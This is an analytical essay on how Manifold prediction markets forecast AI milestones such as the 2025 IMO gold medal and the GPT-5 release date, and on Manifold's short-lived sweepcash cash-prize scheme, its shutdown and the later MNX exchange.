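The students sat the exam on July 15 and 16. On July 19 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, and two days later Google DeepMind announced the same result. Each model scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* calls the medals unofficial, but only the score counted under jack's rules.

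The evidence traders discussed most that spring was how language models performed on the USAMO, the American contest that helps select the country's IMO team. Researchers had given the March 2025 problems to leading models, which scored under 5%. According to one Manifold trader, the models could do so badly after impressive results elsewhere because companies had trained reasoning models mostly on problems with short answers that a computer can check. The trader said this taught the models shortcuts, whereas olympiad graders read the whole proof. FrontierMath also checks only the final answer.

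Google's Gemini 2.5 then scored about 25% on the same problems. Another trader distrusted the score because the model was tested two weeks after the contest, when it might already have been exposed to the solutions.

Other reasons for selling were weaker. One trader bought Ṁ500 of NO after an interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao seemed to imply that AI couldn't solve the problems in four and a half hours. The trader suspected that Tao had inside information. Another guessed that people proposing problems would first try them on a language model and adjust them until the model failed. DottedCalculator replied that the jury picks problems to test students and has no reason to discuss AI.

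Some fall in the probability was reasonable. The USAMO result was evidence that the models then available were bad at proofs, and DeepMind's silver-medal system had needed up to three days for some problems in 2024. But jack's market covered every AI system, including unreleased ones, so it would resolve NO only if every laboratory failed. DeepMind's system had finished one point short of gold in 2024, and its developers had twelve months to make it faster. The Gemini result, if genuine, was also a reason to expect fast improvement. A fall into the 60s would have been easy to defend, but 38% gave too much weight to tests of public models.

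Luck also played a part in the result. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far beyond anything a system had managed. Both companies might have won silver with a less favorable set of problems, so even a well-informed trader could not have justified a probability of 95%. But the same analysis suggests that AI systems already had the necessary ability before the contest, and that many people selling at 40% had underestimated it.

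The January price has a Brier score of 0.05, and the July price has a score of 0.38. In Christiano's units, January's traders beat July's by log₂(0.77/0.38), or about one bit, the same margin by which Yudkowsky beat Christiano. One bit is the score for correctly calling a single coin toss, so this result alone can't show that Manifold's traders were poor forecasters. But the number of traders grew sixfold between January and July while the price moved away from the outcome, which counts against the idea that a price becomes more reliable simply because more people trade.

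### Was real money wiser?

Some time that spring, a trader commented on jack's market that the gold medal was at 30% on "money markets" and 70% on Manifold. Somebody replied that the cash markets were probably about an open-source AI. If both prices had referred to the same event, the gap would have been an excellent opportunity for traders, and perhaps evidence that people think harder when they have cash at stake.

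The reply seems to have been right. According to Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, the rules of Polymarket's cash market relied on two outside competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize. The Grand Challenge accepts only an AI released as open source before the contest, and neither OpenAI nor Google met that condition. Trading on the Polymarket market totaled about $1 million, and in late trades a YES share cost a tenth of a cent. Because the two markets had different rules, a trader who bought NO on Polymarket at 70 cents and one who bought YES on Manifold at 70% could both have been right.

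### How wording decided the payouts

Chen's market would resolve YES if either of the two forecasters, Christiano or Yudkowsky, acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Christiano meant an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky meant that the "technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025. One trader on Manifold avoided the market because of this difference, expecting that by December a company would have a model that had seen the solutions and would insist that it hadn't.

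Early in 2025 two traders argued over whether o3 could settle the market immediately by scoring gold on the 2024 problems. AdamK thought it should count if OpenAI confirmed that the model had never seen them. Eric Neyman disagreed and bought Ṁ10,000 of NO. Christiano, who had made the original forecast, then commented that he would judge only by the 2025 contest, which cleared up the largest ambiguity months before the event.

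The line "resolved Dec 9, N/A" in old copies of Chen's market refers only to a sweepcash version, which Manifold cancelled in December 2024. An earlier comment on the market page says that the question had been "sweepified in haste" and that its criteria weren't good enough for cash prizes. The mana market stayed open and rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. A reader later reported under Christiano's article that it had resolved YES, "with Paul confirming".

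Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), which had 35 traders, resolved NO on July 29. Its creator, Lovre, relied on MathArena, an independent project that had tested publicly accessible models on the 2025 problems and found none close to gold.

One trader objected that Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had won gold with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was available before the contest. Their software had the model write a proof, then repeatedly check it for errors and revise it. Lovre answered that they had given the model hints and sampled many solutions, and that anyone who knows the answers can steer a model towards them. He also offered to pay every YES bettor twice what they would have won if exactly the same prompting, with the same models, won gold or came close on the 2026 problems.

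The same work led to a dispute on Manifold's market *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*. Google had published the model in time, but Huang and Yang had not published their scaffolding (the software around the model) before the contest, and the market's criteria didn't mention scaffolding. One trader argued that the unpublished scaffolding should disqualify the result, but admitted to not being "a disinterested party". The price was 12% on July 9, with nine traders, and 5% during the dispute, with 19.

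The mathematics option in *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, a 16-person Manifold market, resolved YES within days of the announcements. By then the market's creator had also resolved the option for the International Olympiad in Informatics, although the 2025 contest hadn't begun. The creator probably relied on a paper, quoted in the comments, which reported that o3 had reached gold on the 2024 problems. Christiano had refused to accept this kind of after-the-fact test for mathematics.

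### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. About four weeks earlier, on roughly July 12, Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?* had these prices, with 599 traders and Ṁ270,000 in volume:

| Released before | Price | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 24% | NO | 0.058 |
| September 2025 | 75% | YES | 0.063 |
| October 2025 | 85% | YES | 0.023 |
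| November 2025 | 87% | YES | 0.017 |
| December 2025 | 89% | YES | 0.012 |
| 2026 | 92% | YES | 0.006 |

The chance of an August release was the difference between the first two prices, 75% − 24% = 51%. No other month had more than 24%. The average squared error over the six rows is 0.03, which is very good, although the rows overlap and the last few were easy. On whether the release would come in August, the 51% forecast scores 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would score. But somebody with no idea when GPT-5 was coming would have spread the probability over many months and given August much less.

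The same market had done badly when the release was further away. In September 2024, Manifold traders gave a 62% chance of a release before March 2025, which scores 0.38. In April 2025, the most likely month on Manifold's *When will GPT 5 be released?* was May, at 29%, and August had only 10%. That market had just 38 traders, but they too expected GPT-5 too early. Traders kept making this error until about a month before the release. Those who bet on July also lost, when Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025) resolved NO.

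Metaculus' final forecasts also put GPT-5 slightly too late. The last median on H559's *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023), which had about 1,200 forecasters, was August 14. The last median on lbiii's *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), which had 113, was August 12. If Manifold's 51% for August is spread evenly over the month, its median on July 12 was about August 16. Manifold was therefore nine days late, compared with seven and five for Metaculus, but Metaculus' final forecasts could draw on several more weeks of news. The last forecast on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) was 99.9%, compared with Manifold's 92% for a release before 2026, but most of that gap could also come from the difference in dates.

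## The cash sweepstakes and the return to play money

From September 2024 to March 2025, people in most American states could win dollars on selected Manifold questions, including a few about AI. If play money leads people to bet carelessly on AI questions or leave the prices out of date, cash should have improved those prices. But very few people bet cash on AI, and Manifold ended the scheme before anyone knew the answers to those questions.

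### Why Manifold wanted cash prizes

Stephen Grugett made the case for cash in June 2024 on the Complex Systems podcast episode *Betting on the future via prediction markets, with Stephen Grugett of Manifold* (2024). He argued that people "get serious about predicting things" when money is at stake. He also said that the most popular markets tend to attract about ten times as much trading as the next group, so Manifold could put cash prizes on a few clear, important questions and use mana for the rest. But he admitted that play money worked surprisingly well. The host, Patrick McKenzie, a small investor in Manifold, thought that dollars would probably motivate him less than play money.

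The company also needed income. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) that Manifold's growth and revenue weren't too impressive. James Grugett hoped that people who wrote good questions would also earn money from trading fees. In Manifold's *The Future of Prediction Markets*, a June 2024 talk, he celebrated the first user to do this without outside help, who had put up Ṁ50,000 for a market on a SpaceX test flight and made about $1.40 in profit.

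American law made it difficult to run an ordinary betting site. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator, had in practice blocked nearly all real-money election markets, and that May it proposed banning them by default. Alexander described a loophole that sites such as Chumba Casino already used. The company sells points and gives the buyer sweepstakes tokens as a bonus. The buyer gambles the tokens and exchanges any winnings for money. For the scheme to count as a sweepstakes, the company must also give tokens to people who don't pay, such as those who ask by post.

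Some users feared a casino atmosphere, and Robin expected traders to stop sharing what they knew. Austin Chen, who left the company that spring, also had doubts, though he didn't give the cash plan as his reason for leaving. He complained in *Will I regret leaving Manifold?*, under the name akrolsmir, of fewer "weird mechanism geeks" and more speculation that he didn't enjoy.

### Mana loses nine tenths of its value

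In April 2024 Manifold announced that, from May 1, a dollar would be worth Ṁ1,000 instead of Ṁ100. Chen explained why in the comments on *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week* (Thunberg, 2024). The company had issued about $1.2 million of mana, much of it as bonuses to attract users, and had $1.5 million in the bank. If it had to honor all that mana in dollars, it would have little left to run on. At the new rate, the same mana would be worth about $120,000.

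Chen called the change "a terrible solution" and was trying to talk his co-founders out of it. He argued that few users cashed out, so the company didn't need a dollar in the bank for every dollar of mana. Another commenter replied that how people behaved with play money was a poor guide to how they would behave with something close to cash. If customers rushed to withdraw, Manifold's shares might be worthless as backing.

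The announcement also included many other changes to trading. *Manifold exploring real cash prizes*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes plans to end loans after April 30, to stop users sending each other mana, and to stop adding up to Ṁ20 to a market's pool for each new trader. Ending loans made long-running questions less attractive to bet on, and ending the additions to the pool made prices in popular markets easier to move. Both changes could have affected prices in AI markets months before anyone won a cash prize.

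The cash part took longer. Under the first plan, every market would pay out "prize points" that users could exchange for mana or perhaps dollars. By June the company had decided to attach prizes only to questions it picked itself, and James Grugett expected to launch within a month. The encyclopedia entry *Manifold (prediction market)* dates the launch to September.

### How sweepcash worked

Each selected question had two markets on the same page, one in mana and one in sweepcash. They shared a description and comments but had separate traders and prices. According to Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*, the question's creator resolved the mana market and Manifold's staff resolved the sweepcash market. Manifold preferred yes/no questions with clear criteria and early resolution dates.

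To trade for cash, users had to be at least 18, live in one of 46 US states, and give their legal name, date of birth, phone number and address. Residents of Delaware, Idaho, Michigan, Washington state and Washington, D.C. were excluded, as was anyone living outside the United States. Google DeepMind's researchers in London, for example, could bet only mana.

Users got some sweepcash free and more as a gift with certain purchases. They could redeem each unit for a dollar, minus a 5% fee, once they had at least $25 to withdraw. But they could withdraw only winnings from resolved markets. Anyone who sold a position early had to bet the proceeds again and win before withdrawing them.

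This rule made cash less useful on long-range AI questions. A trader who spots a bad price in a 2028 market can normally buy, wait for others to agree, and sell. With sweepcash, selling produced only more sweepcash to bet. To get dollars, the trader had to either hold the position until 2028 or sell, bet the sweepcash on a question that resolved sooner, and win.

### What traders got when the scheme closed

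Manifold announced the shutdown in February 2025. Its notice, posted on markets such as *Will Ukraine control any part of Crimea for at least a week*, said that sweepcash markets closing before March 3 would run as normal. The company resolved the others to a percentage within days, while their mana versions continued. Users had until March 28 to withdraw or donate their whole balance, including sweepcash they hadn't won, though the $25 minimum still applied.

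The percentage was apparently the market's last price. If Manifold resolves a market to a fraction *c*, the payout is

$$\text{payout}=c\times(\text{YES shares})+(1-c)\times(\text{NO shares})$$

One Manifold market was on whether an AI would score above 85% on FrontierMath before 2028. In about November 2024, its sweepcash price was 62%. Ignoring the effect of the purchase on the price, 100 YES shares cost $62 of sweepcash and 100 NO shares cost $38. If the market had stayed open until 2028, one buyer would have received $100 and the other nothing. Instead, Manifold resolved it to 78% on February 13. The YES buyer received $78, a profit of $16, and the NO buyer received $22, a loss of $16. These figures exclude the 5% withdrawal fee.

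The timing mattered because by July the mana price of the same question had fallen to 58%, and at that price the YES buyer would have lost $4.

Partial resolution also fails to reward a trader who is right before everyone else. Suppose someone buys YES at 30% because they believe the true chance is 60%. They expect an average profit of 30 cents a share at the deadline, but if the price is still 30% when the company closes the market, they make nothing. This risk is small on a question with two weeks left, but on one that runs to 2028, a trader also has to guess whether the prize scheme will last that long. The risk was already known, since James Grugett had mentioned in his June talk that users were betting on whether cash prizes would survive 2024.

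### Why it ended

Stephen Grugett explained the decision to Manifold's investors on March 6, 2025. When the company adopted the sweepstakes model, it was a way to get around rules against election and sports markets. Those rules had since loosened, and Kalshi was better placed to benefit. More importantly, he wrote, fewer people had used sweepcash than the company had hoped. Sweepcash made the site more confusing, and users associated Manifold too strongly with play money to adapt.

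He added that new-user conversion and site usage were rising for the first time in months, but his claim covered only about three weeks and he gave no figures. Later events supported the legal part of his explanation. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) reports that by June the CFTC had dropped its appeal in a court case against Kalshi.

Manifold, by then a team of three, had a new plan to earn money from companies. It would run a job board and hold sponsored forecasting tournaments, mainly for technology and finance firms that wanted to recruit its users. This suited its aim of leading in AI forecasting, because many of the people those firms wanted to hire were already betting on AI. The plan could also give traders a financial reason to be accurate without cash betting. If employers took trading records seriously, a good record might be worth far more than the prizes on AI questions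 had been.

### Did cash change the AI markets?

At least five AI questions had sweepcash versions. Two were about FrontierMath and one was about the Olympiad gold medal. The other two were *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, about a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, and *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, about RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills.

| Question | Sweepcash traders | Sweepcash traded | How it ended |
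|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath above 85% before 2028 | 29 | $303.63 | Partial, February 13 |
| Best FrontierMath score in 2025 | 14 | $119 | Partial, February 12 |
| Best Cybench score in 2025 | 7 | $80.60 | Partial, February 13 |
| Best RE-Bench score in 2025 | 6 | $64.23 | Partial, February 13 |
| Olympiad gold by the end of 2025 | 0 | $0 | Cancelled, December 9 |

The five markets had at most 56 traders between them and a total volume of about $567. None reached an outcome, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the cash prices to compare with one for the mana prices.

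The sums were not small by Manifold's standards, though. In the spring of 2025, jack's Olympiad market on Manifold had 142 traders and a volume of Ṁ110,000, or about $110 at Ṁ1,000 to the dollar. The 29 people betting sweepcash on FrontierMath had traded almost three times as much. But many people got their mana free, so its purchase price is a poor measure of how much they minded losing it. The cash markets had so few traders that one or two could set a price.

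There is little evidence of a gap between cash and mana prices. When the sweepcash price of the 2028 FrontierMath question was 62%, traders in the mana market had recently placed orders at 55% to 62%, which suggests the prices were close. Early in 2025, a mana trader filled an order to buy YES at up to 86%, and the sweepcash market closed at 78% soon after. Those prices could reflect a gap of several points, but they may be two weeks apart. A trader reported a large gap for the Olympiad gold, but the questions had different rules.

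Between November and February, the number of sweepcash traders on the FrontierMath question rose from nine to 29, and the amount traded rose from $53 to $304. The prizes may not have caused this increase, because OpenAI announced o3 and its large improvement on FrontierMath during those months. The cash period also began in the month o1 was released and included the release of DeepSeek R1, so AI trading would probably have grown without prizes.

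Traders kept talking in the comments under the same question, despite Robin's fear that they would stop once they had cash at stake. They discussed whether AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, could tackle FrontierMath. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, who had seen the problems, usefully pointed out that some used concepts AlphaProof's proof language didn't support. But this was only a small test of Robin's fear, because most people in the thread were betting mana, and the few with cash in the market had perhaps ten dollars each at stake.

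### The manipulation experiment with cash

Rasooly and Rozzi planned a more direct test of whether money makes traders correct bad prices. They registered a plan to repeat the random bets from their mana experiment using sweepcash. They would push the price up by four points in about half of 110 markets and down by four in the rest, then record prices daily for a week.

The two groups would start eight points apart. Based on the busier markets in the mana experiment, the researchers estimated that a four-point gap would remain after a week, and they chose 110 markets to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The design is less suited to showing that cash traders are much better than mana traders at correcting the error. With the noise they assumed, a two-point gap would be statistically significant only about 30% of the time, so a nonsignificant result could mean that traders had corrected the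 whole error or only three quarters of it.

The two experiments differ in bet size as well as currency. The sweepcash plan allowed markets where a four-point move cost up to $500, while the limit in the mana experiment was about two dollars. A faster recovery with sweepcash could simply reflect the larger profit from correcting a bigger bet.

The plan included only yes/no markets resolving by the end of 2026, so the result would not cover the four AI questions in the table that people traded. The yes/no FrontierMath question runs until 2028, and the other three had several possible answers.

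### Five million mana in debt

People still took large risks with play money. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* describes a trader who noticed that Manifold's prices rarely get close to 100%, even when the outcome is certain. He borrowed heavily from other users and from Manifold, and lost the mana betting on Joe Biden, then Kamala Harris, then Canada's Conservatives. He tried to escape his debts by getting a market on the Canadian election resolved wrongly and quickly repaying them with the proceeds. His transfers were soon reversed, which left him about Ṁ5 million in debt, or $5,000 at Ṁ1,000 to the dollar.

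Bets on near-certainties are risky as well as slow to pay. Someone who spends Ṁ950,000 on YES at 95% gains Ṁ50,000 if right and loses the whole Ṁ950,000 if wrong, so one mistake cancels 19 successes. A loan makes the bet easier to place but doesn't improve the odds. Once a trader owes more than they can repay, further losses make no difference to them, so they have a strong incentive to bet on a long shot or resolve a market falsely. The bets in this case were on politics, but the same borrowed mana could have moved the price in almost any of the AI markets.

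### MNX

Stephen Grugett has since returned to real money with MNX, a separate company he founded in autumn 2025 with Ian Philips, also from Manifold. MNX is an exchange for trading on the AI economy, and Digital Today reports that it raised $6.4 million. The launch announcement, reproduced in *Manifold spin off MNX*, lists contracts on the future valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, the rental price of AI chips, shares in companies such as Nvidia, and scores on AI benchmarks. Customers can trade some of these with borrowed money. In March 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 423* described MNX as a place for "sophisticated traders" to hedge their investments in AI, and linked to a test version.

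In a newsletter post listed on Reletter, the founders cite Manifold's Olympiad forecasts among their reasons for building MNX. That is generous, since the forecasts' record was mixed. A week before the exam, traders on jack's market thought a gold medal unlikely.

MNX hasn't replaced mana. When it launched in February 2026, a user running a market on Manifold's next change of direction ruled that the launch didn't count, because Manifold still worked as before. A commenter on the launch announcement objected, much as Robin had, that if people can bet anonymously, what insiders know gets lost in the crowd and other traders have no protection against them. The commenter added that requiring real names wouldn't help much, because insiders could bet through relatives.
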